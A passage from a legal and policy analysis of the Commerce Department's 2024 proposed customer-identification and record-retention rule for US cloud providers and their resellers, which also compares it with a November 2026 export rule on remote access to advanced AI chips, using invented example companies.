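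BIS listed "maintaining a secure recordkeeping system" among the tasks of running a program, but the calculation has no entry for such a system. The table's explanation of the staff time mentions only collecting and verifying information, though BIS wrote elsewhere in the proposal that the same 20 minutes would also cover record-keeping. Even then, BIS counted only the cost of an employee's time on each new account. It added nothing for software, encryption or storage, or for finding a file when the police ask for it.

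The estimate also doesn't depend on how long providers keep the records. BIS multiplied the number of new accounts by the cost of handling each one, so the total would have been $71.5 million whether providers had to keep the files for a month or for 20 years. BIS asked the public about the burden of a two-year period but had not estimated it.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition told Commerce that its estimate left out the additional secure systems providers would need to hold sensitive information for years after customers leave. The coalition is right, though it did not estimate the cost of storage either. One of its members estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up an identification program, whereas BIS had allowed 80 hours of a manager's time, or $9,440. The member would have to pay for such a program, so it may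 have had reason to estimate high, but connecting an outside identity-checking service to a sign-up system would certainly take more than two weeks of one manager's time.

The coalition also thought that BIS had counted far too few accounts and companies. It argued that if the rule covers web hosting, every new website that signs up with a US provider could require a check, and there are nearly 200 million live websites. It suggested that a census category with more than 17,000 companies would fit BIS's definition better than the telecommunications resellers. Using 17,000 companies in BIS's high estimate would raise the yearly total to about $662 million. That is likely too high, because many companies in the category probably do not rent out infrastructure. But BIS described four large providers as dominating the market, and 1,000 new foreign accounts a year seems much too low for any of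 them.

By a rough calculation, the length of the period would add little to a provider's bill. Suppose a company opens 1,000 accounts a year for foreign customers, and each stays open for three years on average. The company would eventually have about 3,000 files on open accounts and, if it kept files for two years after closure, another 2,000 on closed ones. If each file took up ten megabytes, enough for several passport scans and a long log, all 5,000 would fit in 50 gigabytes, which costs a dollar or two a month to store at ordinary cloud prices. Most of the expense is in building a secure system and controlling who can use it, which a provider would have to pay for even if the period were 90 days.

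The risk of theft is a better argument for a short period than cost. A thief who copied the company's records would get the files of about 2,000 closed accounts with a two-year period, or about 250 with a 90-day period. In either case, the thief would also get the 3,000 files on open accounts.

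## Who would hold the file when service is sold through a reseller or foreign subsidiary

Maravel might never deal with the company that owns its server. Suppose Tarn, an invented US provider, owns a server in Virginia that Maravel could rent in four ways. Maravel could sign a contract with Pell, a reseller in Ohio, or with Vouga, a reseller in Porto whose only tie to Tarn is its account. It could also buy from Tarn's branch office in Lisbon, or from Tarn Portugal, a separate Portuguese company that Tarn owns. The server is the same each time, but under the proposal by the Bureau of Industry and Security different companies would hold Maravel's file:

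| Seller | Who identifies Maravel and keeps the file | Minimum period | What Commerce could demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pell, a US reseller | Pell | Two years | Pell's written program and yearly certification, from Pell |
| Vouga, a foreign reseller | Vouga | Probably two years, through its contract with Tarn | Vouga's written program and yearly certification, from Tarn |
| Tarn's Lisbon branch | Tarn | Two years | Tarn's written program and yearly certification, from Tarn |
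| Tarn Portugal, reselling Tarn's service | Tarn Portugal | Probably two years, as for Vouga | Tarn Portugal's written program and yearly certification, from Tarn |

### A US reseller

BIS treats a US reseller as a provider in its own right, so Pell would have to identify Maravel and keep its file for two years. Pell would answer directly to Commerce and face the same penalties as Tarn.

Section 7.302(b) would let Pell save some work by adopting Tarn's identification program, if Tarn agrees and Pell is "only a reseller". But a program is a set of procedures, so Pell would still have to check Ana Reis's passport and store the result. A reseller that also rents out a few of its own machines doesn't fit that wording, though it could write a program much like its supplier's.

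In the preamble, BIS wrote that a reseller could also "rely on" its supplier's program, but the regulatory text does not include that phrase. The phrase may mean that Tarn could carry out the checks for Pell. In that case, the two companies should agree in writing which of them keeps the file, because both are US providers and each might assume that the other had it.

It is less clear whether Tarn would need its own file on Maravel. BIS defined a customer as someone who contracts with a provider, and Tarn's contract is with Pell. If Pell's owners are also US persons, Tarn might not need an identity file on anyone. But BIS wrote in the preamble that the exemption for accounts opened by Americans ends when the customer resells any part of the account to a foreign person. The regulatory text also exempts accounts opened "for use by" a US person, but Pell opened its account for others to use.

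BIS probably didn't want two files, because it wrote that US resellers would be responsible for establishing who their customers are. A single file also exposes less personal data to thieves. However, investigators would need a second subpoena, because the server's internet address would lead them to Tarn, and Tarn could name only Pell. A US court can easily compel both companies to respond, so this would normally delay investigators by days or weeks.

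### A foreign reseller

Vouga is a foreign customer of Tarn, so Tarn would have to keep an identity file on Vouga. That file would not name Maravel, but it might contain traces of Maravel if Vouga's customers signed in to Tarn's control panel. If they used Vouga's website instead, and Vouga's software passed their commands to Tarn, Tarn's log would show only Vouga's address.

Vouga would hold the file on Maravel. Section 7.303(b) would require Tarn to ensure that Vouga runs a program meeting section 7.302(d) to (f), which covers verification, record-keeping and periodic checks. Those paragraphs include the two-year retention period, in section 7.302(e)(2). But Vouga is not a U.S. provider, and the sentence that sets the period would require only "U.S. IaaS providers" to retain the records.

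The most natural reading is that Vouga takes the provider's place wherever section 7.302(e) applies to Vouga, including in the two-year clause. Otherwise, Vouga would have to make and maintain records but with no minimum period, which would defeat the purpose of requiring them.

A lawyer for Vouga could reply that BIS mentioned foreign resellers whenever it wanted to include them. Section 7.302(d)(1)(iii) required US providers "and all of their foreign resellers" to obtain the basic details. In the preamble, BIS named foreign resellers in the two paragraphs on making and securing records but left them out of the next paragraph, on the two-year retention period. On this view, Vouga could decide how long to keep its files, and its program might call for deleting them after a month.

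The proposal could also be read to require Tarn to keep Maravel's file. Section 7.302(e)(2) covers all the records required under section 7.302(e)(1), including records on customers who buy from a foreign reseller. Read literally, it therefore requires US providers to keep their resellers' files. BIS is unlikely to have intended this, since it described no way for the file to get from Vouga to Tarn and included no such transfers in its cost estimates. But American investigators could get the file much more easily if Tarn had it.

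A drafting error seems the most likely explanation. BIS described the standard for foreign resellers' programs in four places, using three different ranges of paragraphs. Sections 7.302(c) and 7.303(e) refer to paragraphs (c) to (e), section 7.303(b) refers to paragraphs (d) to (f), and section 7.305(a) refers to paragraphs (b) to (f). All three ranges include the record-keeping paragraph, so the inconsistency mainly affects whether Vouga would have to recheck Maravel's details periodically. BIS could settle the retention question by adding "and their foreign resellers" to the two-year clause.

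### A duty that depends on the contract

Even on the natural reading, Vouga would have to keep the file for two years only because Tarn made that a condition of Vouga's account. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) concluded that the US provider would be responsible for enforcing the identification requirements on foreign resellers.

If Vouga deleted Maravel's file after six months, Commerce could penalise Tarn under section 7.309(a)(3) for continuing to do business with a reseller that doesn't implement its program. Tarn could close Vouga's account or sue for breach of contract. A lawsuit would probably achieve little, because losing the file would cause Tarn almost no harm that a court could compensate.

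Tarn would therefore be wise to write the two-year period into the contract and state when it starts. A contract that only required Vouga to comply with section 7.302(d) to (f) would be as unclear as the rule.

Commerce would have some power over Vouga itself. BIS's proposal would impose civil penalties on anyone who "knowingly causes" a violation and prohibit misleading the department "indirectly through any other person". Vouga might be liable under both provisions if it invented figures for a certification that Tarn then submitted. But Commerce would struggle to collect a penalty from a Portuguese company with no American assets.

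The Secretary of Commerce could also use the special measures in Trump's order against a reseller with a pattern of supplying servers for attacks. Under section 7.307, providers would have at least 180 days to comply, and a measure would lapse after 365 days unless the Secretary extended it. A measure could shut the reseller out of the American market, but it would not recover any of the reseller's files.

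### The reseller's program and its customers' files

If Commerce asked for Vouga's written program, Tarn would have ten calendar days to provide it. The document might explain that Vouga accepts passports and company register extracts, tests each card with a small charge and deletes files after two years. It would not mention Maravel. Commerce could use it to judge whether Vouga's procedures were adequate and give Tarn a deadline to fix any shortcomings.

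Tarn would also submit a yearly certification for every foreign reseller. Each certification would include the reseller's number of customers, the tools it uses to detect attacks and the number of foreign customers it has not yet verified. For each unverified customer, the reseller would supply the date the account began and a plan for completing the check. Commerce might learn that Vouga had 1,200 customers and had not verified 40 of them, but it would not routinely learn who they were.

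Reports on AI training are an exception. If Maravel trained a covered model on the server, Vouga would have to report the training to Tarn within 15 days, along with Maravel's identifying details. Tarn would have to pass the report to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction.

The proposal would also let Commerce assess a provider's compliance, request an audit of its procedures, and review particular transactions under existing rules on technology supply chains. Such a review might lead to a demand for some customer records, but the proposal gives Commerce no general power to collect identity files.

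Police could serve a subpoena on Pell for Maravel's file, but a US subpoena has no direct force against a company in Porto. Prosecutors would normally ask the Portuguese authorities for help under a legal assistance treaty, which often takes months. Trump anticipated this difficulty in his 2021 executive order, which requires the Secretary, when deciding on special measures against a country, to consider whether the United States has such a treaty with it and how well American officials have been able to obtain information there.

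These delays would use up part of the retention period. Suppose Vouga closed Maravel's account on 31 January 2027 and investigators traced an attack to it in mid-June 2028. If the treaty request took eight months, it would reach Vouga in February 2029, when Vouga could already have deleted the file. Investigators might persuade Vouga to preserve the file sooner or send it voluntarily, though European privacy law could restrict what Vouga sends. BIS did not propose making resellers' accounts conditional on a promise to cooperate with American requests.

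### When the reseller relationship ends

Under section 7.303(e), if Tarn had evidence that Vouga had no working program or was making no good-faith effort to prevent attacks, it would have to take steps to close Vouga's account and, where relevant, report the suspected attack. It would have to end the relationship within 30 calendar days if it knew that Vouga had not fixed the problem, or if continuing would increase the risk of abuse. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so Tarn could not safely ignore warnings.

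BIS did not state clearly when the 30 days begin. The preamble suggests that they begin when the provider receives the evidence, and it does not mention giving the reseller a chance to improve. The regulatory text appears to give the reseller that chance and to start the 30 days when the provider learns that the problem remains.

Neither the preamble nor the text covers what happens to the reseller's files. If Tarn closed Vouga's account on 31 March 2027, it would have to keep its own file on Vouga until 31 March 2029, so investigators could still find out who owned Vouga. But the contract that obliged Vouga to keep Maravel's file would have ended, and Tarn could no longer threaten to close the account.

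This would happen with the resellers that need the most supervision. Tarn would have dropped Vouga because Vouga kept poor records or tolerated attackers. If Vouga had knowingly served attackers, it would have good reason to destroy whatever records it had, and up to 30 days to do so before losing the account.

Honest customers would lose their servers too. If Maravel accepted Vouga's offer to move it to a European supplier, its account with Vouga would stay open. Vouga would then have its own reasons to keep current details on Maravel, but it would no longer be reselling an American service, so no American rule would require it to keep the old sign-in log.

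Tarn could protect the files with a contract clause that, like many confidentiality clauses, stays in force after termination. The clause could require Vouga to keep each file for the rest of its two-year retention period or give Tarn a copy. But a reseller that had already lost its account might ignore the clause. It would be safer for Vouga to deposit encrypted copies throughout the relationship with an independent custodian, who would release them only in response to a valid legal demand.

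Section 7.302(e)(3), which limits third-party access, would probably permit this because BIS allows any lawful access, though Vouga would also need a legal basis under European privacy law. BIS asked the public about the contractual difficulties of ending a reseller relationship, but not about who should keep the files afterwards.

Bankruptcy could also leave files without a reliable keeper. If Pell failed, a bankruptcy trustee would normally take control of its records. Pell would still have a duty to retain them as a US provider, but the threat of a fine does little to deter a company that can't pay its existing debts. If nobody paid for the storage, the files could disappear within weeks. BIS would require providers to notify Commerce of significant changes in their business. That notice wouldn't itself preserve the files, but it might alert the department in time to ask the trustee for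 help.

If Vouga failed, a Portuguese administrator would manage its records and would have no obligations to Commerce. Tarn could at most bring a contract claim alongside Vouga's other creditors. A buyer of Vouga's business would probably take over the files of current customers, but it would have less reason to want files on closed accounts, which the two-year period is mainly meant to preserve. BIS's reseller provisions do not mention successors.

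### Resellers that sell to other resellers

Vouga might rent the server to Tisza, a smaller reseller in Budapest, which then rents it to Maravel. In the regulatory text, BIS defined a foreign reseller as a foreign person with an account for supplying the service to third parties. It did not specify which company the account must be with, so Tisza's account with Vouga would make it a foreign reseller. But in one passage of the preamble, BIS described foreign resellers as having an account with a US provider, and Tisza has no such account.

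The regulatory text would prevail in a final rule, and it appears to cover Tisza, because section 7.303(a) applies to providers that "contract with, enable, or otherwise allow" foreign resellers to resell their products. Tarn would have to ensure that Tisza ran an identification program and include Tisza in the list of foreign resellers it sends to Commerce, even though Tarn had no contract with Tisza and might never have heard of it. The practical solution would be for Tarn to forbid further resale or require Vouga to include the same terms in its own reseller contracts.

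Each company in the chain would know only its own customer. An investigator would have to get Vouga's name from Tarn, Tisza's from Vouga and Maravel's from Tisza, probably with separate requests to the Portuguese and Hungarian authorities. The retention periods would also run separately. If Tisza closed Maravel's account in January 2027, it could delete the file in January 2029. An investigator who reached Tisza in March 2029 might find that nobody could identify Maravel, even though Tarn and Vouga had complete files on their own customers.

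Some customers resell without telling their provider. Someone could rent 50 servers from Tarn under one name and sublet them through an online forum. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition asked Commerce to limit reseller accounts to products that a company buys for resale with the provider's express authorization. This would reasonably protect providers from responsibility for resale they know nothing about. But it would also exclude the resellers least likely to keep files, and a provider could avoid its duties by tolerating resale it never formally approved. BIS could instead limit the duty to resale the provider knows about, and its definition of knowledge would already cover a provider that deliberately avoided finding out.

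### Foreign branches and subsidiaries

A US company's foreign branch is part of that company, so it counts as a US person. If Maravel bought from Tarn's Lisbon branch, Tarn would be its provider and would have to keep the file for two years, even if the branch stored it in Portugal. American investigators could normally serve a demand on Tarn in the United States, because the CLOUD Act, a 2018 federal law, covers records that a provider controls even when they are held abroad. European privacy law might still give Tarn conflicting obligations.

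Tarn Portugal is a separate company under Portuguese law, which makes it a foreign person. In response to the 2021 notice, several commenters asked Commerce whether foreign subsidiaries would count as providers. They argued that including them would exceed Trump's order, because the order concerns threats from American infrastructure products, not from products that foreign subsidiaries offer. BIS agreed to exclude foreign subsidiaries from the definition of a US provider.

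The commenters' argument is only partly convincing. Trump defined a US infrastructure product as one owned by a US person or operated on US territory. Tarn's server in Virginia meets both tests, and would still meet them if a Portuguese subsidiary sold access to it. The argument works better for a subsidiary that runs its own servers in Portugal. A stronger reason for the exclusion is that Trump directed the rules at US persons and specifically included foreign branches, but didn't mention subsidiaries.

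A subsidiary that is excluded from the definition of a provider can still be a foreign reseller. Suppose Tarn Portugal buys capacity from its parent, Tarn, and rents it to Maravel in its own name. A parent and its subsidiary would normally have a formal agreement and record the payments for tax purposes, which is enough to create an account. BIS made no exception for companies in the same group, so Tarn Portugal would be a foreign reseller, and Tarn would have to ensure that Tarn Portugal ran an identification program.

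The duties would fit this relationship awkwardly because Tarn might have to stop supplying its own subsidiary within 30 days if Tarn Portugal neglected its program. In practice, Tarn would probably replace the managers instead. The file would be more likely to be kept than with Vouga, because Tarn could order its subsidiary to keep it and could take over the records if the subsidiary closed. A US court might also find that Tarn controls those records and order Tarn to produce them.

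The result would change if Tarn Portugal only found customers and Maravel's contract was with Tarn. Maravel would then be Tarn's own customer, just as if it had bought from the branch. Which company keeps the file could therefore depend on which one signed the contract, even if Maravel dealt with the same salesperson either way.

If Tarn Portugal owned its servers in Lisbon and sold the service independently, the proposal would probably not require anyone to keep a file, because Tarn Portugal would not be a US provider and would have no Tarn account to resell from. This could exclude many customers of American cloud companies that own their foreign data centers through local subsidiaries, although the November 2026 export rule applies to some overseas data centers because of the chips they use.

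That result is uncertain if Tarn supplied the software that runs the Lisbon servers. BIS did not explain who owns an infrastructure product when one company owns the machines and another owns the software. If the product belonged to Tarn, Tarn Portugal might be reselling it after all. Maravel could not tell from its invoice whether its provider was supposed to have a file on Maravel.

### Objections to the reseller duties

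The Internet Infrastructure Coalition objected that BIS had ignored how companies sell infrastructure. The owner of a server may have no reason to collect the end customer's contact or payment details, because the reseller manages the relationship and sends the bills. Resellers also guard their customer lists. If a reseller had to give its list to the server's owner, the owner could offer the same customers a lower price and bypass the reseller. The coalition wanted BIS to divide the duties more carefully among the companies in the chain.

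The commercial concern is real, but most of the proposal already assigns the checks to whichever company contracts with the customer. Tarn would have to collect Vouga's program and statistics, not its customer list. The objection is stronger where BIS's wording suggests a different division of duties, as in the preamble's remark about Americans who resell to foreigners and the retention clause that mentions only US providers. BIS could answer most of the objection by stating that the seller that contracts with the end customer keeps the file.

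The coalition also didn't want companies that build applications on rented servers to count as resellers. If such a company lets its users upload information but not run their own software, BIS's definition of infrastructure already seems to exclude it. A clarification would still help small software companies that can't afford a lawyer to interpret the definition.

BIS excluded domain-name registration services from the rule, but not lookup services. The coalition warned that the rule could still cover registrars as resellers of the services that registries provide. That would undo a deliberate exclusion, so the coalition's request for clarification is reasonable.

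Providers might also object that BIS would require them to "ensure" that foreign resellers maintain and implement adequate identification programs. For reports on AI training, section 7.308(f) would require only "all reasonable efforts" to ensure compliance, and a provider would suspend a reseller that failed to comply until the reseller gave adequate assurances. A provider that inspected Vouga carefully but received false records might still break the rule on identification programs. BIS did not explain why it chose the stricter standard for those programs. Reasonable efforts followed by suspension would be fairer to both the provider and Vouga.

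BIS's cost estimates give little idea of how closely it expected providers to supervise their resellers. The agency assumed that between a quarter and three quarters of US providers have at least one foreign reseller. Educating resellers would take each of those providers 120 hours of a manager's time and ten hours of a lawyer's, at a one-time cost of $15,730. Processing reports from resellers and reports on AI training would then cost each provider between $4,084 and $11,000 a year.

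These figures don't depend on the number of resellers, which BIS said it couldn't estimate because providers keep it confidential. The 120 hours would give a provider three working weeks to explain the rule to a single foreign reseller, but only about 14 minutes for each of 500. BIS left out the resellers' own costs because they would fall on foreign companies, though resellers would probably pass some of them on to customers or ask American suppliers for better terms.

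Foreign resellers could avoid the duties by buying from a non-American provider. Commenters warned Commerce that the threat of special measures might drive foreign customers away from US services. Resellers might leave too, particularly small ones that would have to set up an identification program for a few American servers. If many did, investigators would lose the American suppliers that could at least have told them which reseller to ask.

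A US provider could apply for an exemption for a particular foreign reseller that has a good program for deterring abuse. The Secretary of Commerce would decide using the same kind of evidence as for a provider's own exemption. The exemption would relieve an honest reseller of much of the work, but it would also remove its requirement to keep identity files.

### Foreign resellers after the revocation of Executive Order 14110

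President Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 affects foreign resellers more than anyone else in the chain, because BIS wrote that it was proposing the foreign reseller requirements as that order directed. US resellers are US persons who offer infrastructure, so their duties come from Trump's own Executive Order 13984. Tarn's duties when it sells through a foreign branch also come from Executive Order 13984.

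Commerce could still argue that the older order, Executive Order 13984, gives it enough authority. In section 1, Trump called for procedures to verify any foreign person who is a "lessee or sub-lessee" of American infrastructure. A sub-lessee rents from someone who is already renting, as Maravel does when it buys from Vouga. Trump also wrote that foreign resellers help foreign actors evade detection. He listed what the regulations must contain "at a minimum" and authorised the Secretary to make the rules necessary to carry out the order's purposes.

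The history of the proposal supports this argument. In its 2021 notice, Commerce asked about customers who buy through resellers, two years before President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. BIS's list of legal authorities for the proposed regulations also includes Executive Order 13984 but not Biden's order.

The main argument against it is that Trump's order puts the duty to verify on US providers and does not mention identification programs run by foreign resellers. Biden also added a specific instruction, perhaps because his administration thought the older order was not enough, though he may simply have wanted to make sure that Commerce acted. BIS used the phrase about sub-lessees to explain why US resellers should count as providers, but relied on Biden's order for foreign resellers.

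Commerce could probably keep some version of the foreign reseller duties, but it would have to give new reasons for them, because courts judge a rule by the reasons the agency gave when it adopted it. It would also have to remove the reference to Executive Order 14110 from the statement of purpose in section 7.300(a).

Relying on Trump's order alone could also change who should hold Maravel's file. The order calls for rules on the records that "United States IaaS providers must securely maintain", which may be why BIS mentioned only US providers in the two-year clause. Commerce would therefore be on firmer legal ground if it required Tarn to hold the files of its resellers' customers, or at least to guarantee access to them. Investigators could then subpoena Tarn for Maravel's file, even after Vouga had lost its account or gone bankrupt. Resellers would object to giving a supplier their customer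 lists, but an independent custodian could hold the files for Tarn without letting Tarn read them.

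## The November 2026 export rule for overseas data centers

The 2024 proposal would not cover American companies' foreign subsidiaries that run their own servers. Some of those servers now come under a different Bureau of Industry and Security rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a license to send advanced AI chips to a data center that will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Chip sellers and data centers therefore have to find out who the customers are, and older export regulations require records of such transactions to be kept for five years.

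The November rule has its own identifier, RIN 0694-AK50, and neither finalises nor withdraws the 2024 proposal. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public can comment. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that this let Commerce skip much of the usual process. BIS filed the text on 16 November, published it on 19 November and will accept comments until 19 January 2027.

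### Renting chips that a company cannot buy

BIS already required a license to supply advanced chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips were going to a third country. But the company could rent the same chips in someone else's data center. This gap existed because BIS had concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to export rules, and had reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

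Megaspeed International, which runs data centers and has an office in Singapore, is one company suspected of using this gap to sell Chinese companies remote access to American AI chips (McQue, 2026, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*).

BIS argues that rented computing power can train AI models for weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation just as well as purchased chips can. In a press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency described the aim as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. It also disclosed that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. ("Super intelligence" is the federal government's new term for artificial intelligence, under Executive Order 14434.)

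BIS controls the chips and asks what the data center will do with them, but it still does not treat renting out a server as an export in itself. Because the rule applies to the chips, it can reach a Singaporean company that has no American owner and no account with an American cloud provider. It normally does not cover a data center in Virginia that buys its chips from an American supplier, because that purchase involves no export.

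### Twelve million units of processing performance

The license requirement applies when a data center provides the companies concerned with an aggregate total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12,000,000. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. This lets BIS compare chips that work with numbers of different lengths. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,840.

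At that rate, a customer could rent about 757 H100s before reaching the threshold, or roughly 95 servers with eight chips each. Nvidia's later B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 would exceed it. In October 2023, BIS set one of its main limits for individual chips far lower, at a TPP of 4,800, according to a summary on Mondaq, a website that publishes law firms' articles. It would take more than 2,500 chips at that limit to exceed the new threshold.

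TPP measures how fast chips can work, so the figure alone doesn't reflect how long a customer uses them. Renting 1,000 H100s for a weekend would put a company over 12,000,000, while renting 500 for three years would not.

An operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's chips between two connected buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, explains that BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", which share resources and balance workloads as a single system. The firm suggests that operators consider separating the computing power they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

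How to count several customers is less obvious. If three unrelated Chinese companies each rented 300 H100s, each would have about 4.8 million units and together they would have about 14.3 million. BIS refers to "companies" in its summary of the rule but to "an entity" in its background explanation. Of the law firms, Morrison Foerster uses the plural and Wiley Rein the singular. A cautious operator would add the three companies' totals together.

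These numbers make the rule nearly irrelevant to the intruders the 2024 proposal targets. An intruder who needs one ordinary server for three days does not use advanced AI chips. Even if Maravel rented a whole server with eight H100s for its seabed maps, it would use about 1 percent of the threshold.

### What sellers and data centers must know about customers

A chip seller needs a license if it has "knowledge" that a data center will provide this much computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of the listed places. As in the 2024 proposal, awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking. BIS expects data centers and chip exporters to check their customers thoroughly and find out whether anyone in those places owns or controls them, directly or through other companies.

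The 2024 proposal also covers ownership, but there BIS wanted to be able to find the individuals behind an account, so a provider would look for beneficial owners. For the export rule, the main aim is to identify the ultimate parent company and where it is headquartered.

The two tests can give opposite results. Suppose a company listed on the Shanghai stock exchange has thousands of shareholders, none of them near the 25 percent threshold, and owns a subsidiary in Singapore. Under the 2024 proposal, the file on the subsidiary might contain only the names of its managers, but for the export rule, the Shanghai parent is decisive. Now suppose a Chinese citizen living in Singapore owns a small software company and runs it from an office there. Her name, address and passport would go into the identity file, but her nationality alone would not give her company a Chinese headquarters or parent.

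A minority investor in Beijing who owned 30 percent of a Singaporean company would not normally be its parent. But a seller would need to check whether the investor could control the company in other ways, because BIS expects due diligence to cover indirect control.

The export rule also requires an operator to know things that the identity file would leave out, such as how much computing power each relevant customer can use. The operator may also have to know what the customer is using that power for, because BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online retailers use to suggest products. An operator that relied on this exemption for a Chinese retailer would need some evidence that the retailer wasn't training other models on the same chips. That evidence could be hard to get without looking at the retailer's data.

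The two rules also treat resale differently. Under the 2024 proposal, each seller in a chain would mainly identify its own customer. BIS's export rule covers "direct or indirect access", so a data center that rents 1,000 H100s to a reseller has to ask who will end up using them. This should produce better information about large customers than the 2024 proposal would, because the data center and the chip exporter both risk a violation if they ignore signs that the real user is Chinese.

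The headquarters test, however, does not depend on a passport, a card number or a sign-in log. A data center operator could confirm that Maravel is based in Lisbon and has no parent company without learning Ana Reis's address.

### Five years from the latest event

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists ten parts of the Export Administration Regulations that the November rule amends, including part 762, which contains the main record-keeping rules for exports. The amendment to part 762 is probably minor. In August 2026, BIS's *Part 762* listed records for three license exceptions connected with the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that BIS never enforced. BIS has now rescinded most of that scheme, though Morrison Foerster reports that BIS kept one of the three exceptions, for chip manufacturing. BIS would have to remove references to any exception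 it abolished. Its summary of the November rule mentions no change to the retention period.

Under section 762.6, companies must keep records for five years from the latest of several events:

- the export of the item from the United States
- any known reexport, transfer within a foreign country, transshipment or diversion of the item
- any other termination of the transaction, "whether formally in writing or by any other means"

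A separate starting date applies to records about foreign boycotts.

Section 762.6 counts its five years from "the latest of" several dates, which makes clear when the period starts. BIS's 2024 proposal left this unclear by counting two years from the date an account is closed "or" last accessed, although BIS had a model for clearer wording in its own regulations. Under section 762.6, even after the five years have passed, a company may not destroy a record that BIS or any other government agency has requested, formally or informally, unless the agency agrees in writing.

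Part 762 applies to anyone subject to US jurisdiction who takes part in a covered transaction, which clearly includes an American chip exporter. It also applies to anyone, in the United States or abroad, whom another export provision requires to make and keep records. A foreign data center that applies for a license falls into this second group, at least for its license documents. It is less certain whether Part 762 covers a foreign data center that never needed a license.

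Companies must keep contracts, correspondence, notes, financial records and other records "pertaining to" a covered transaction, if they made or obtained them. BIS did not list customer identity files among these records. Companies would probably have to keep a rental contract with a Chinese-owned customer if that contract is the reason the chips need a license, and a chart of the customer's owners if the data center sent it to the chip seller. They probably would not have to keep an ordinary rental contract with Maravel, because it has little to do with any decision about exporting the chips.

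The main weakness of export records as a substitute for identity files is that Part 762 makes companies keep the records they have but does not list identity details for them to collect. A data center would have to keep a sign-in log only if it had one and the log pertained to the controlled transaction. Section 762.3 also exempts 36 types of business records, including sales summaries and records of a customer's credit status.

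However, the government can get these records more easily than identity files under the 2024 proposal, which gives Commerce no comparable general power over those files. Under section 762.7, BIS officials can ask to inspect and copy the records, and can issue a subpoena if a company in the United States refuses. Companies abroad that have to keep records must also produce them on request.

### A Singapore data center and its Chinese-owned customer

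Suppose an invented Singaporean company, Selat, runs a data center with its own chips. One of its customers is Quill, a drug research company whose office is also in Singapore but whose ultimate parent is headquartered in Shanghai. On 1 March 2027, an American supplier, Harrow, ships 1,000 H100s to Selat, which rents them all to Quill. The chips have a combined TPP of about 15.8 million, so the shipment requires a license under the new rule. BIS reviews these license applications case by case and, in this example, approves Harrow's.

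Harrow would have needed a license even if Quill had been a Singaporean university. BIS now requires a license for advanced chips going to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand or Brazil, where it sees a higher risk that someone will divert them. Companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is American are exempt from this second requirement if the sellers file certain reports, but not from the first.

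Quill's contract ends on 30 June 2029. Its staff sign in for the last time that day, and Selat closes the account.

Harrow must keep its contract with Selat, its license papers and whatever it obtained about Quill until at least 1 March 2032, five years after the export. The date could be later if the transaction with Selat ended after the export, for example because the sale included several years of maintenance.

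When Selat can delete its records depends on what "the transaction" covers. If it covers only the purchase of the chips, Selat could delete them in March 2032 as well. If it includes the use that BIS licensed, the transaction ended when Quill's contract did, and Selat must keep the contract and its ownership checks until 30 June 2034. The second reading seems better, because Quill's use of the chips was one of the reasons for requiring the license. It is also safer for Selat.

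Under the 2024 proposal, nobody would have to keep a file on Quill. Selat is not a US person, and it has no account with a US provider to resell from. The result changes if Tarn, the US provider from the earlier examples, owns the chips:

| Seller to Quill | Export records, now | Identity file, under the 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Selat, with its own chips | Harrow until at least 1 March 2032, and Selat probably until 30 June 2034 | None |
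| Selat, reselling the use of Tarn's chips in Singapore | Tarn probably until 30 June 2034, with Selat's duty less certain | Selat, probably until 30 June 2031, through its contract with Tarn |
| Tarn's Singapore branch | Tarn, probably until 30 June 2034 | Tarn, until 30 June 2031 |

In the last two rows, the export records would probably outlast the identity file by three years. But they might contain little more than Quill's contract, its corporate structure and how much computing power it rented. Investigators who wanted to know which employee had signed in on a particular night would need the identity file, which the provider could delete from July 2031.

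Chips that change hands or purposes later are harder to track. Suppose Selat had bought the chips in March 2025 for a Singaporean bank and first rented them to Quill in 2028. BIS treats this change as a new event that requires the data center's owner or operator to get a license. Selat's five-year period would then start no earlier than 2028. Harrow's period would restart only if Harrow knew about the change. Otherwise, Harrow could delete its records, which would never have included Quill, in March 2030.

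If Quill rented only 500 H100s, the new end-use license requirement would not apply, and the argument for keeping Quill's contract under part 762 would be much weaker. Harrow might still have asked about Quill before the sale, in which case it would have to keep the answers. It would want to keep them anyway, because they would show that it had no reason to expect a violation.

BIS could put more pressure on Selat than on Vouga, the small reseller in Porto, because a data center that wants the next generation of American chips has a strong reason to answer BIS's questions. BIS has also warned that it may put foreign companies involved in evasion on the Entity List, which restricts their access to American goods, or temporarily prohibit exports to them.

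### Objections to the rule

Much of the early criticism concerns existing customers. A data center that was already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license to continue. Otherwise it will "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's assertions about the legal status of these earlier arrangements "contestable".

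Operators have a reasonable complaint. They could cite the 2009 and 2014 opinions and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) guidance of 31 May, in which the agency said that genuine data center operators who otherwise followed the rules did not have to stop ongoing activity. But in the same guidance, the agency reminded exporters that they still needed licenses for chips meant for companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. An operator that bought chips specifically for such a customer is therefore in a weaker position than one that found the customer afterwards.

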